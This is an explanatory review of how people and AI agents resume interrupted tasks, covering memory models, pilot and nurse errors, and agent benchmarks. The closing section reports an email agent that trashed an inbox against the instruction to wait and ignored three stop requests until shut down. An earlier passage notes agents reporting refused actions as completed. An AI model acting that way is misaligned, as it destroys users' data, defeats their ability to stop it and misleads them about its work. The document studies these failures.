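Even people who return to an interrupted task are slow to restart it. Psychologists measure this delay as the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the suspended task. The most common explanation is the memory-for-goals model, which Altmann and Trafton (2002) tested on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players must repeatedly set goals aside and return to them.

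In the model, every goal has a level of activation, and people act on whichever goal is most active. A goal becomes more active each time a person brings it to mind, and fades with time:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the time since they formed it.

Suppose a woman writing a report has just decided to check a figure when her phone rings. In the four seconds she takes to answer, she brings the goal to mind six times, so its activation is ln(6/√4), or 1.10. She doesn't think about the figure during the 32-second call, so by the end the goal is 36 seconds old and its activation has fallen to ln(6/√36), or 0. She has brought the caller's request to mind eight times in those 32 seconds, which gives it an activation of ln(8/√32), or 0.35. The request is now more active than the goal, so when she hangs up she will probably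 act on the request and leave the figure unchecked.

Rehearsal can change the outcome. If she had thought of the figure six more times during the call, its activation would have been ln(12/6), or 0.69, and she would probably have gone back to it. If she had thought of it only twice before picking up the phone, its activation would have fallen to −1.10. Activation also fades more slowly as time passes, so another 32 seconds on the phone would have lowered the original goal's activation by only a further 0.32.

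A cue associated with a goal can also raise the goal's activation above that of its rivals, as Labonté and Vachon (2021) explain in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*. Seeing the unchecked figure might be enough. Trafton and Harrison (2023) use the same idea in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* to model how people respond to the target word in the 1990 key-press task.

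The formula implies that longer interruptions do more harm. Hodgetts and Jones found this with the Tower of London, a similar puzzle, where people took more time to retrieve a goal the longer they had left it. People were also slower after a more complex interruption. The formula doesn't include complexity, but a harder task presumably leaves less opportunity to rehearse the goal.

The key-press experiments fit the model less well. The wait lasted 40 seconds with or without the interruption, so participants had to hold the intention equally long, and under the model only missed rehearsals can explain the loss. If so, 20 seconds of comparing drawings should have caused a greater loss than 10, but there was no sign that it did.

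Hirsch and colleagues tested a different explanation of the resumption lag. People may actively suppress the old task when interrupted, rather than just let it fade, and then have to overcome that suppression when they return. Participants made a fixed sequence of judgements about digits, for example their colour, then whether they were odd or even, then their size. Sometimes a larger digit appeared before the last judgement, and participants had to make a different judgement about it first. If people suppress what they were just doing, returning to the same kind of judgement should take longer than moving on to a new kind.

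In all three experiments it was quicker, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds. The last step before an interruption apparently stays active. This is evidence against suppression and fits a model in which goals fade gradually, though the experiments didn't measure the fading.

These interruptions took a single key press but slowed the next response by 76, 69 and 229 milliseconds. They did not reliably cause mistakes. Researchers distinguish errors in carrying out a step from errors in choosing which step to do, such as skipping or repeating one, and they attribute the second kind to memory. Hirsch and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more errors after interruptions, but in their own first experiment, people chose the wrong step about 3% to 4% of the time with or without an interruption. This was probably because the task had only three steps, which made it hard to lose one's place.

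People can also look at the task to work out where they were. Labonté and Vachon had 110 people track five of twelve moving dots, and sometimes interrupted them with arithmetic for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving out of sight. People with better working memory picked out the right dots more accurately after interruptions of all three lengths. People who were good at visual search resumed faster, but only after the 15- and 30-second interruptions. When the situation has changed a lot, looking again seems more useful than remembering how things stood.

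### What counts as an interruption for an agent

The scaffold sends the model the whole text at every step, so the passage of time doesn't affect an agent's memory, and the formula's T has no counterpart here. If a user closes a laptop in the middle of a task and opens it the next morning, the model receives the same text as it would have a second later, although the world may have changed overnight and a login may have expired. An interruption can therefore harm an agent's memory only by adding text or by triggering compaction, which rewrites the text.

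Several ordinary events add text in this way. A user may make a new request before the agent has finished the last one. A tool call may fail, and the agent may spend the next 20 turns repairing a software installation. The agent may also break off to do a subtask, such as finding out how a program works before changing it. In each case, the agent has to return to the original task with a lot of unrelated text between the instruction and its current turn.

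Few experiments directly test whether agents can return to a task after doing another, and some studies of "interruption" test something else. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users interrupted web tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. Success usually rose because the interruption supplied information that the agent needed and the researchers had deliberately left out. The study tests whether an agent can change course, since the agent has no second task to finish before returning to the first.

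It does show one relevant kind of error. An agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the web form, and then reported times for the wrong journey.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) also deals with models that have to answer before they finish reasoning, or whose problem changes midway. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to task switching. They found that a conversation about one task often made models worse at the next, but they didn't test a return to the first task. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), navigation agents suspend one sequence of tasks for another. When they return, they receive the next instruction again, so they have little need to remember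 it.

### Voice agents that don't finish their reports

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) is the agent experiment most like the human comparison of delays and interruptions. It tested five commercial voice agents, which can listen while they speak. Each agent read out five-item reports, and a simulated user broke in to ask either for a pause or a question. The agents had instructions to resume the report in both cases. On average, they resumed 74% of the time after a pause and 49% after a question, even though they answered every question.

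One agent, GPT Realtime 2, hardly ever resumed. Without it, the averages are 91% after a pause and 61% after a question, so the difference doesn't depend on that agent. The figures for single agents are rough because each had only 20 cases per condition, but all five did worse after a question.

This looks like the human result, in which waiting did little harm and a second task did a lot. But the two conditions also differed in their cues. The user's return after a pause was a fairly clear sign that the agent should continue, whereas after answering a question the agent had to go back to the report by itself. He and colleagues also think that a request to pause signals more clearly than a question does that the report isn't over. The pause may therefore resemble Dodhia and Dismukes's "End of interruption" message more than the 40-second wait.

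Some of the failures had a cause that people don't face. Software sends speech to the user's device faster than the device plays it, so an agent may treat a sentence as delivered when the user has cut it off, and then skip items the user never heard. Gemini 3.8 Live resumed after 90% of pauses but left out 43% of the information, so the problem was more a faulty record of its progress than a failure to resume.

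He and colleagues also tested adding requests while the agents were working. When a user asked for five things and didn't interrupt, the agents reported all the results 80% of the time on average. When the user added a sixth request partway through, they reported everything only 59% of the time. If each result had been as likely to be reported as before, the extra one would have lowered the rate only to about 77%. The agents rarely missed the new request, and three of the five agents reported its result every time, so most of the omissions must have been among the earlier requests.

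### Coding agents with five tasks at once

In *Switch-SWE* (November 2026), Chang, Ma and colleagues measured whether coding agents can return to unfinished work. They divided each of 200 programming tasks from 19 Python projects into a series of requests, based on the original bug reports and reviewers' comments. In the uninterrupted version, an agent received a task's requests one after another. In the switched version, it received them in the same order, but with requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same project in between.

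Each task had its own copy of the code, so work on one could not overwrite another, and every request specified which copy to use. The agent had to recover the earlier requirements and its own progress from one long conversation, but it didn't have to remember to return to the task, because the user told it to in the next request. Hidden tests then checked the final code for the main task.

All seven agents did worse when they switched tasks. On average, they solved about 46% of the tasks without interruptions and 34% with them, a loss of 11.5 points. Claude Opus 5 scored highest without interruptions but fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, while GLM-5.3 fell only from 49% to 43% and scored highest with them. Chang and colleagues chose the tasks partly based on earlier runs, so the average loss may differ for coding tasks in general.

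Their records show two common problems. Agents sometimes confused the requirements of different tasks, as when one planned to submit changes from all the copies instead of only the right one. They also lost track of what they had done. In one session, an agent added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet.

Interruptions similar to the main task seem to have harmed the coding agents less than dissimilar ones, the opposite of what several studies cited by Labonté and Vachon found in people. The agents lost 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks changed files in the same folders as the main task, and 14.9 when they changed files elsewhere. Work on nearby code may have left useful information in the conversation. However, the two groups contained different main tasks, and even the "far" interruptions were coding tasks in the same project.

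Chang and colleagues also built an add-on that prepares the text for the model. One part hides the history of unrelated tasks, and the other keeps a short record of each task's goal, constraints and progress. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hiding unrelated history raised success in switched sessions from 31.5% to 42.5%, and adding the record raised it to 47%. With GLM-5.3, success rose from 43% to 46.5% and then to 48.5%. With both parts in use, both models did about as well with interruptions as without them.

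Most of the gain came from hiding text. People can't remove a phone call from memory before returning to a report, but a scaffold can do nearly that for an agent. The result also suggests that the agents failed largely because of the text the interruptions had added. However, the add-on also changed how the agents' software summarised old history, so it may have prevented deletions too.

Unlike the human experiments, this one doesn't control for session length. McDaniel and colleagues kept the wait at 40 seconds and changed only what happened during it. In the switched coding sessions, agents processed 4.5 to 11 times as much text as in the uninterrupted ones, so the loss may come from session length rather than switching. Length alone is a plausible cause, because Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting steps or joining tasks together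 and found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as the tasks grew. A fair test would compare a switched session with an equally long session on a single task.

### Task records that software enforces

An agent that jumps between tasks has to know which steps are finished, which are waiting for something else, and which the user has cancelled. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how best to give an agent that information. Their agents managed a purchasing project with steps such as asking suppliers for quotes and choosing a vendor. A simulated user asked for the steps out of order over 44 turns, and partway through cancelled one step and changed what some others depended on.

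Each project also contained traps. Twice the user asked for a step too early, and twice the user mentioned a finished step again, with a new work-order number but no request to repeat it. The user also asked about the cancelled step, and once gave a real order to redo a step. To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line with the step's code and the current work-order number, so a program could score every action exactly. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. An agent that got 98% of turns right would complete only about 41% of projects if its errors were independent.

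Zhang and colleagues gave the agents the same projects in four ways. In the first, the agent had only the original plan and the conversation. In the second, each turn also included a checklist that was always accurate. In the third, software worked out which step the user meant and told the agent what to do about it, for example that the step was already done. In the fourth, the software gave the same instruction but also refused any action that broke the rules. These are the results for ten-step projects, with 128 projects behind each figure:

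| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The most common mistake in the conversation-only condition was repeating a finished step, and the checklist did surprisingly little to prevent it. In one project, the user brought up the delivery insurance again after the agent had already arranged it. The agent with the checklist noted that the step was marked as done, then did it again. It had evidently read the checklist correctly, so the failure was in acting on what it read. This resembles the human lapses, except that people recall the instruction only afterwards, when someone asks.

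The wording of the original plan also mattered a great deal. When the plan did not say that each step should happen only once, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 27% of projects with the conversation alone, and reasoning raised this only to 29%. Some of these failures were misunderstandings, since an agent could reasonably assume that a new work-order number meant a new order. Reasoning made a large difference once the plan stated the rule.

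Agents did better with a list they wrote themselves than with the accurate checklist. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects when it kept its own record, compared with 55% with the checklist, even though nobody checked the record for errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing something down influences a model's later behaviour more than reading it does. This resembles the finding that people returned to a task more often after forming an explicit plan, though the resemblance may be superficial.

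The near-perfect scores for enforcement reveal little about the agent, because the software did the remembering. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program with no memory, which tried to carry out every request it received, would succeed 99% of the time behind the same gate. The lead over plain instructions is also uncertain for Qwen3-235B. It was no longer reliable when Zhang and colleagues stopped treating the mention of a code in a refusal as an attempt to act.

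Enforcement depends on the software having accurate information. When another model rephrased the user's requests in more varied language, the software still matched about 98% of them to the right step, but success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. Agents with only the conversation or the checklist did no worse on the rephrased requests. A single wrong match can cause the software to report an unfinished step as finished, and an agent that follows the software then skips that step. Enforcement can't prevent this omission because it can only block actions, not make the agent perform them.

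Refusals can also mislead the user. With the smaller model, the agent's reply listed 70 of 86 refused actions as completed, because the agent received the refusal only on the next turn. Sending the refusal in the same turn solved this.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on other tests. In an airline customer-service benchmark, enforcing the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the policy even without enforcement.

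On PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands, enforcement worked less well than showing the agent its record. Qwen3-235B scored 77% with the record and 70% to 72% with the two gates. Software can track whether an errand is finished, but here the gate had to rely on a model to judge whether it was time to act. When the gate enforced this judgement on Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's score fell to 55%, below the 63% it scored with no help. The gate blocked about 22 actions in each run, 17 of which the agent should have taken.

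## Forgotten actions in aviation and hospitals

Experiments in which students forget to press a key don't show whether people forget in the same way when lives depend on remembering. In the early 2000s, Dismukes and his colleagues at NASA studied airline pilots to find out. Airline manuals prescribe almost every step from before engine start to shutdown, so researchers can usually tell when a pilot has left one out.

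Dismukes describes three studies in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*. In the first, one researcher sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary Boeing 737 flights and took notes on 36 crews from two airlines. Two others went through an airline's simulator training for first officers. The researchers saw too few errors to analyse, but they learned what pilots have to remember and when. In the second, the group reviewed the official reports on 19 major US airline accidents between 1991 and 2001 in which crew error played a central role.

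The third study used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots voluntarily report things that went wrong. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports, a random fifth of those about airline operations in 2001. They found 105 memory errors, 75 of them by pilots and the rest by controllers or maintenance workers. Of the pilots' errors, 74 were failures of prospective memory. In the one exception, a crew remembered another crew's clearance instead of their own.

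These figures don't show how often pilots forget each kind of thing. Pilots who send in a report get immunity from prosecution, so they tend to report errors that could get them into trouble, such as flying through an assigned altitude. They have less reason to report forgetting a radio frequency and looking it up on a chart. The researchers also had to infer the mental error behind each incident from a short written account. Dismukes concludes only that prospective errors are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable than retrospective ones, and the evidence seems to support little more than that.

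The imbalance is less surprising than it looks. Experienced pilots are unlikely to forget how to lower the landing gear, and cockpit documents supply many of the facts they might forget, but neither experience nor documents help a pilot who doesn't think of the landing gear at all.

### Situations in which pilots forget

For each forgotten action, Dismukes and his colleagues asked what else the pilot was doing, whether the action was habitual, which cues normally prompted it, and whether those cues were present. Some cases resembled the standard laboratory task. For example, a controller might ask a crew descending through 15,000 feet to report passing 10,000, and the crew would have to remember to do so for perhaps five minutes while flying.

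Researchers had rarely run experiments on four other situations: interruptions, multitasking, the absence of a cue that normally prompts a habitual action, and cases where a pilot does the usual thing out of habit instead of the unusual one he intended.

Interruptions are especially common at the gate, where flight attendants, gate agents and mechanics come in with questions while pilots work through a long series of steps before starting the engines. A common error is to answer the question and then go on to the next task, leaving the interrupted one unfinished. Often nothing in the cockpit clearly shows that a step is incomplete. Dismukes suspects that pilots also confuse the day's preparation with the thousands they have done before, and so seem to remember finishing the step.

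His interruption experiment with Dodhia supports pausing briefly before turning to an interruption. People returned to the unfinished block of questions 48% of the time when the interruption was abrupt, and 65% when a blank screen appeared for four seconds before it. A written reminder during those four seconds did no better than the blank screen. A pilot who pauses before answering the mechanic may therefore gain as much as one who gets a reminder.

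The best example of a missing cue comes from an airline captain who landed his own private plane with the wheels up. By his own analysis, he habitually lowered the landing gear when the runway passed under his wing, as it does when a pilot flies alongside the runway before turning to land. This time he flew straight in, so the runway never passed under the wing and nothing prompted him to lower the gear.

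The largest group of incident reports, 27 of the 74, involved missing cues. Thirteen reports described crews that landed without clearance, and in all but one, the crew had forgotten to switch the radio from the approach controller to the tower. Normally the approach controller tells a crew to switch, and they do so immediately. In these cases, the controller had told them to switch later, at a set point on the approach. This turned a habit into a deferred intention, and reaching that point was a much weaker cue than a voice on the radio.

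Most of these crews noticed the mistake shortly after landing, when they went to switch to the ground control frequency and found the radio still tuned to approach. Landing is a habitual cue for using the radio, and it prompted them as usual.

In 19 of the 74 reports, a pilot busy with one task forgot to monitor another. In one report, the flight director, an instrument that guides the pilots' steering, failed shortly after takeoff. The captain asked the first officer to change a switch, and while the first officer was looking for it, the aircraft passed through the altitude the controller had assigned.

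Pilots also forget to monitor even when they have plenty of time to do both tasks. In a simulator study, pilots looked outside much more once aircraft on possible collision courses began to appear, but within minutes of the last one they were looking outside almost as little as before. Dismukes suggests that people find it hard to keep checking when they repeatedly find nothing.

Of the remaining 28 reports, half involved habit and half involved what Nowinski and colleagues call poorly formed intentions. In one report from the second group, ground control closed a runway while a crew was taxiing to it. The crew turned round, went to a different runway and took off with the heading still set for the first. They would probably have said they meant to change it, but they may never have explicitly formed that intention. This category is the least reliable because it depends on the researchers'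 guesses about what pilots thought at the time.

### The aircraft on the runway at Los Angeles

Controllers also have to defer actions. In an example from Stone et al. (2001), a controller can't clear an aircraft for takeoff until other aircraft are out of the way. On the evening of 1 February 1991, a controller at Los Angeles had to delay a small commuter aircraft's takeoff clearance in this way, and a USAir jet landed on top of the aircraft while it waited on the runway, killing 34 people.

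The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the controller's last few minutes of radio traffic. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:03:38 | Skywest 5569 asks to take off from an intersection partway along runway 24 left |
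| 18:04:44 | The controller tells it to move onto the runway and wait while other traffic crosses further down |
| 18:05:02 | She tells a Southwest jet that it will follow the commuter aircraft |
| 18:05:16 | She clears Wings West 5006 to cross the runway and tells its crew that traffic will hold in position |
| 18:05:53 | She clears USAir 1493 to land on runway 24 left |
| 18:06:08 | Wings West 5072 calls for takeoff, and she begins looking for its missing paperwork |
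| 18:07 | USAir 1493 lands and hits Skywest 5569 |

At 18:04:44, the controller formed a deferred intention to let Skywest go once Wings West 5006 had crossed, so the crossing was her cue. But the crew of 5006 had left her radio frequency by mistake, and she had to call them repeatedly. When they came back, she talked with them in an exchange the NTSB considers unnecessary, and at one point she called them by the name of an aircraft she had dealt with more than four minutes earlier.

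The controller still knew about Skywest at 18:05:16, because the traffic holding in position was Skywest. Thirty-seven seconds later, she cleared USAir to land on the same runway. The NTSB believes that she became preoccupied with flight 5006 and forgot about Skywest. She cleared USAir to land 69 seconds after telling Skywest to wait, an interval no longer than many in laboratory experiments.

Seeing the aircraft on the runway should have reminded the controller of it, but it was dark and the intersection was about 3,900 feet from the tower. Skywest's crews switched on their strobe and landing lights only after receiving takeoff clearance, so the aircraft was harder to see because it was still waiting for her to clear it. Tower staff said afterwards that lights on a terminal building also made that part of the airport difficult to see at night.

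The ground radar display at her position was out of service. The NTSB could not tell whether it would have helped, because someone who has forgotten an aircraft has no particular reason to look for it on a screen.

Controllers tracked each flight with a paper strip. To save work for the ground controller, who directs aircraft along the taxiways, the Los Angeles tower had stopped passing strips through that position. The controller in charge of the runway therefore had to find out where each aircraft was and remember it. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident was this lack of backup and the Federal Aviation Administration's poor supervision of its towers, and that both led to her lapse.

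The NTSB also blames the search for the missing strip, but this argument is weaker. By the NTSB's own timeline, Wings West 5072 called for takeoff 15 seconds after the controller had cleared USAir to land, so the search can't have caused that clearance. It did take her attention off the runway during the last minute, when she might still have noticed the mistake.

This was more than a failure of prospective memory. The NTSB thinks that, having forgotten Skywest, she saw 5072, an aircraft of the same type, on a taxiway in front of her and took it for Skywest. If so, she not only forgot what she had intended to do but also falsely believed the runway was clear. She could still recall the flight afterward. After the crash, she asked her colleagues whether they could find Skywest and told her supervisor she believed USAir had hit it.

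She may also have been a weaker controller than most. Six weeks earlier, a supervisor had noted that she lost track of the separation between aircraft and used the wrong call sign for one. He discussed this with her but did nothing more. But she was fully qualified, and the evening was not exceptionally busy. She described the traffic as light to moderate, though the NTSB calls her workload normal in one passage and abnormally burdensome in another.

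### Controllers and pilots in simulators

Nobody can rerun the evening in Los Angeles without the missing radio call, but psychologists at the University of Western Australia have done something similar with a simulator in which students manage a sector of airspace. The students accept aircraft entering the sector, hand off aircraft leaving it, and change altitudes to prevent conflicts, the controllers' term for two aircraft coming too close together.

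Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, ran two experiments with 60 students each. The students had two deferred tasks, which were to resolve a particular conflict later and to hand off a particular aircraft in a different way from usual. Each interruption lasted 27 seconds. Some students got a blank screen, some a demanding memory test and some a second sector of airspace.

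Even the blank screen made students slower to return to the conflict, and the harder interruptions did not slow them further. But students were more likely to forget the conflict completely after managing a second sector than after looking at a blank screen. None of the interruptions affected the unusual handoff.

This last result was odd, so Wilson and colleagues followed it up in 2019, in the study that found interruptions harmless and longer waits harmful. They suspected that students in the first study had done well because they had about a minute to recover after the interruption. To test this, they varied the time before and after it. A message told students to hand off one aircraft with an arrow key instead of the usual H, and the aircraft flashed 37, 77 or 117 seconds later to show that it was ready. In half the trials, students spent 27 seconds of that wait on another sector, sometimes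 right up until the aircraft flashed.

Interrupted students did no worse even when they had no time to recover. The errors that became more common after longer waits were reversions to the usual H key. Each of the 70 students in the analysis did up to 32 trials, so this is a much better test than the key-press experiments with two interrupted waits per person. Oddly, 70% of the students said the interruption had made this task harder than any other.

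Wilson and colleagues suggest that an interruption might make people forget a conflict but not a handoff because conflicts are more complex, or because the handoff has a more reliable cue. The aircraft being handed off flashes at a predictable time, and the student has to act on it anyway, whereas no flash signals a conflict. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but if the cue matters more, the aircraft at Los Angeles was more like the conflict, because the controller had to remember to look for it.

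The effect of waiting is less settled. Stone and colleagues had found no difference between one-minute and five-minute waits in a similar simulator. Their participants had to remember several deferred tasks at once, and Wilson and colleagues think each new instruction may have reminded them of the other tasks.

Having to remember the handoff also made students worse at their other tasks. They prevented 82% of conflicts, compared with 88% when they had nothing to remember, and took about 60 milliseconds longer on ordinary handoffs. Loft's review, *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, describes such effects across a series of these experiments. The missed conflicts are more worrying than the slower key presses and harder to explain as caution alone, since a student who is merely being careful about which key to press should still notice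 two aircraft converging.

These findings all come from students with little training. In the 2019 study, they had about half an hour of instruction and two five-minute practice runs. Wilson said in an interview for *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory* (Dolan, 2018) that expert controllers would forget deferred tasks far less often and that he would like to repeat the work with them.

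At least one simulator study did use qualified people. In *Prospective Memory Failures in Aviation*, Van Benthem, Herdman and colleagues (2015) had 101 pilots fly a simulated Cessna 172 around an airfield with no control tower, where pilots have to announce their positions to one another by radio. The researchers varied how busy the pilots were and how noticeable the cues for each call were, and counted the calls the pilots remembered to make. Pilots forgot more calls when they were busy and when the cues were hard to notice.

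The effect also depended on the pilot. Among pilots with low cognitive health scores, younger pilots made 78% of the calls with inconspicuous cues and older pilots made 61%. These figures compare age groups, so they don't show how much a better cue would help. Van Benthem and colleagues expect the largest benefit for pilots with low scores when they are busy.

### Interrupted nurses and doctors

Research in hospitals has relied mostly on watching people work. For *Association of interruptions with increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), Westbrook, Woods and colleagues observed 98 nurses preparing and giving drugs on six wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. They recorded every interruption and every departure from procedure, then compared these records with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

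Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four. However, nurses made about three clinical errors for every ten drugs they gave without interruption. Westbrook and colleagues point out that interruptions are only one contributor, and a ward without them would still have had most of its errors.

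It is also unclear how many of these errors involved prospective memory. A nurse who forgets to come back and check a patient has failed to carry out an intention, but one who misreads a label has not. The share of interrupted tasks that people never resume is a more direct measure. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Sloane, Donkin and colleagues, 2023) cites research that puts this share at 13% to 18%, and reports that emergency doctors are interrupted as often as seven times an hour.

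If both figures applied to the same doctor, an eight-hour shift would include 56 interruptions and leave seven to ten tasks unresumed. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure is for people in general. The doctor would not have forgotten all of those tasks. A colleague may have taken over, or the patient may no longer need the test the doctor was about to order.

Intensive-care nurses face the added difficulty that many of their interruptions come from coworkers. In a 2010 study of these nurses, Grundgeiger and colleagues noted that a coworker who asks for help also gives the nurse the deferred task of returning to what she was doing. Objects around the bed can help by reminding her to return to it.

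### Would fewer interruptions mean fewer errors?

Observational studies can show that interruptions and errors occur together, but not that one causes the other. A complicated drug takes longer to prepare, so the nurse has more chances to be interrupted and to make a mistake. A ward in crisis probably has more interruptions and more errors too. Westbrook and colleagues call interruptions an independent source of error because the association remained after they adjusted for differences between hospitals and nurses, but they could not adjust for everything that makes one drug round harder than another.

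Radiology is a useful comparison because interruptions there have been studied both in practice and by experiment. Sloane and colleagues cite a study in which radiology residents were 12% more likely to make a diagnostic error in their final reports when they had been interrupted. In an experiment reported in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) had 26 students search 20 chest scans for small lumps (nodules), and interrupted them with ten sums during half of the scans.

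The students took 8% longer over the interrupted scans, not counting the time for the sums, but missed no more nodules (1.8 per scan, compared with 1.9 without an interruption). Eye tracking showed that they had lost their place. Only 23% of their first looks after returning to the scan were at the quarter of the lung they had just been searching, which is no better than chance. Over the next half minute, they went back more often than usual to areas they had already seen.

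So the interruption impaired the students' memory, but they could make up for it because the scan was still there and they had no time limit. A radiologist with a queue of patients might not search again so thoroughly. The students also had no medical training and missed 30% of the nodules in any case, so a small effect on accuracy could have been hard to see. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that every disruptive interruption harms the patient.

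Another problem with banning interruptions is that many carry information somebody needs. In one analysis of radiologists' work that Williams and Drew describe, only 10.6% of interruptions had nothing to do with medicine. Sloane and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of pages to hospital doctors were not urgent. The other third or so may have been urgent, and a doctor often can't tell which pages are urgent until she has answered them.

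Hospitals have tried to protect nurses from interruptions while they give out drugs. In one study, nurses wore vests with a message asking people not to disturb them. Interruptions fell by 75% and medication errors by 66%. In an intensive care unit, a no-interruption zone reduced interruptions by 41%.

These effects are large but have proved hard to maintain. Several studies abandoned the vests because people seemed to take them to mean that nurses should not be "bothered", and others found that staff went back to their old habits. Sloane and colleagues call the vests somewhat controversial and want more randomised experiments, since most research on interruptions in health care is observational. They also describe a less drastic scheme that reduced interruptions without cutting anyone off, in which staff telephoned only in an emergency and sent a message about anything else.

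The zones are modelled on the "sterile cockpit" rule, which US regulators introduced in 1981 to keep distractions out of the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, such as takeoff and landing. Sloane and colleagues consider the rule a success. But it would have done little to help the controller in Los Angeles, who was distracted by one aircraft that had to cross a runway and another that needed to take off, because handling them was her job. When interruptions are part of the work, it makes more sense to help people return to what they were doing. On some tasks, even two seconds' warning before an interruption helps.

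### Familiar steps and familiar surroundings

The pilots in Dismukes's accident reports forgot steps they had done thousands of times, whereas laboratory participants forget instructions they received a few minutes earlier. Of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error played a part, five centred on a pilot forgetting a routine step. Two crews didn't set the flaps, one didn't set a hydraulic pump correctly, one didn't turn on the heating for an airspeed sensor, and one didn't set the wing panels that help an aircraft stop after landing. In all five, the second pilot didn't notice the omission, and the crew didn't catch it when they ran the checklist.

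Delta Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988, killing fourteen people, after the crew tried to take off without setting the flaps. They had expected a long wait, but a controller moved them to the front of the queue, and they hurried through their preparations. When the flight engineer read out the item for the flaps, the first officer answered at once that they were at 15 degrees and that the green light was on, presumably repeating the answer he had given on every other flight.

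Experience didn't protect these pilots, and in one respect it may have made them more vulnerable. With enough practice, each step in a procedure prompts the next without the pilot having to think about it. This works extremely well when the usual prompt is there, and when Dismukes was writing, only about one airline flight in a million ended in a fatal accident or the loss of the aircraft. But when the prompt is missing, the pilot may have no separate intention to do the next step, because he never needed to form one.

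Something similar seems to be true of ordinary errands. Dismukes and his colleagues asked eight people to keep a diary of things they meant to do, and collected 69 examples. In 22 of these, the person had chosen a specific cue in advance, but they came across it in only 14 cases and remembered the errand in eight of those. By contrast, 51% of all successful retrievals came when people happened to notice something that reminded them.

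The diary study was small, and all eight people had studied psychology and knew the theories, which may have influenced what they wrote down. But it exposes a gap in the laboratory work. An experimenter who tells people to press a key at the word "dog" also makes sure that "dog" appears. Outside the laboratory, people often choose no cue, or choose one they never meet, and then depend on whatever is in front of them to remind them.

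Grundgeiger and colleagues conclude more broadly from intensive care that tasks, colleagues and the physical environment form a single system that can support a person's memory or make demands on it. On this view, when the managers at Los Angeles stopped passing strips through the ground controller's position, they reduced that controller's paperwork but also removed some of what the next controller would have used to remember the aircraft on her runway.

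## Constraints deleted when an agent's history is summarised

The controller at Los Angeles could still name the forgotten aircraft after the crash. An agent has no such memory of an instruction once compaction has removed it, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the summary keeps.

### How compaction works

According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the company's agent software summarises the history by default when it fills 90% of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* gives the same default for Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, compares the history's size with the limit after every model turn. The summary can therefore come at any point in the work, including between a user's instruction and the first action it governs.

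The scaffold then asks a model to write the summary, usually the one that has been doing the work, though Docker lets developers use a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues reproduce two widely used requests. In the first, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the history so that the model can continue the task, and asks for anything helpful, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The second, used by OpenClaw, comes from a project called Pi and has fixed headings for the goal, progress, decisions and next steps, as well as one for constraints and preferences.

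Scaffolds differ in which messages they replace with the summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the company's service drops every message before the summary. OpenClaw summarises older turns and leaves recent messages intact, and Inspect keeps the system message and the original input. A rule in the user's first message therefore stays in context in Inspect, but in the other two it does so only if the summary repeats it. OpenClaw also keeps the full history on disk, but the model doesn't see that copy on its next turn.

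### The inbox in February 2026

Tom's Hardware reports that Summer Yue's agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to look at one more inbox. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The screenshot of her messages that Willison describes shows that the agent searched the inbox in batches, then issued a command, labelled "Nuclear option", to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what was going on and told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

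Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that the same routine had worked on her "toy inbox", but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. This is plausible, but it is her own explanation, and she had some doubts about it. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent might still have had instructions to be proactive. Yue answered that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

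Losing the first instruction to compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Those messages were recent, so OpenClaw should have kept them intact. Perhaps they didn't reach the model during the run, but nobody has published the records that would settle this.

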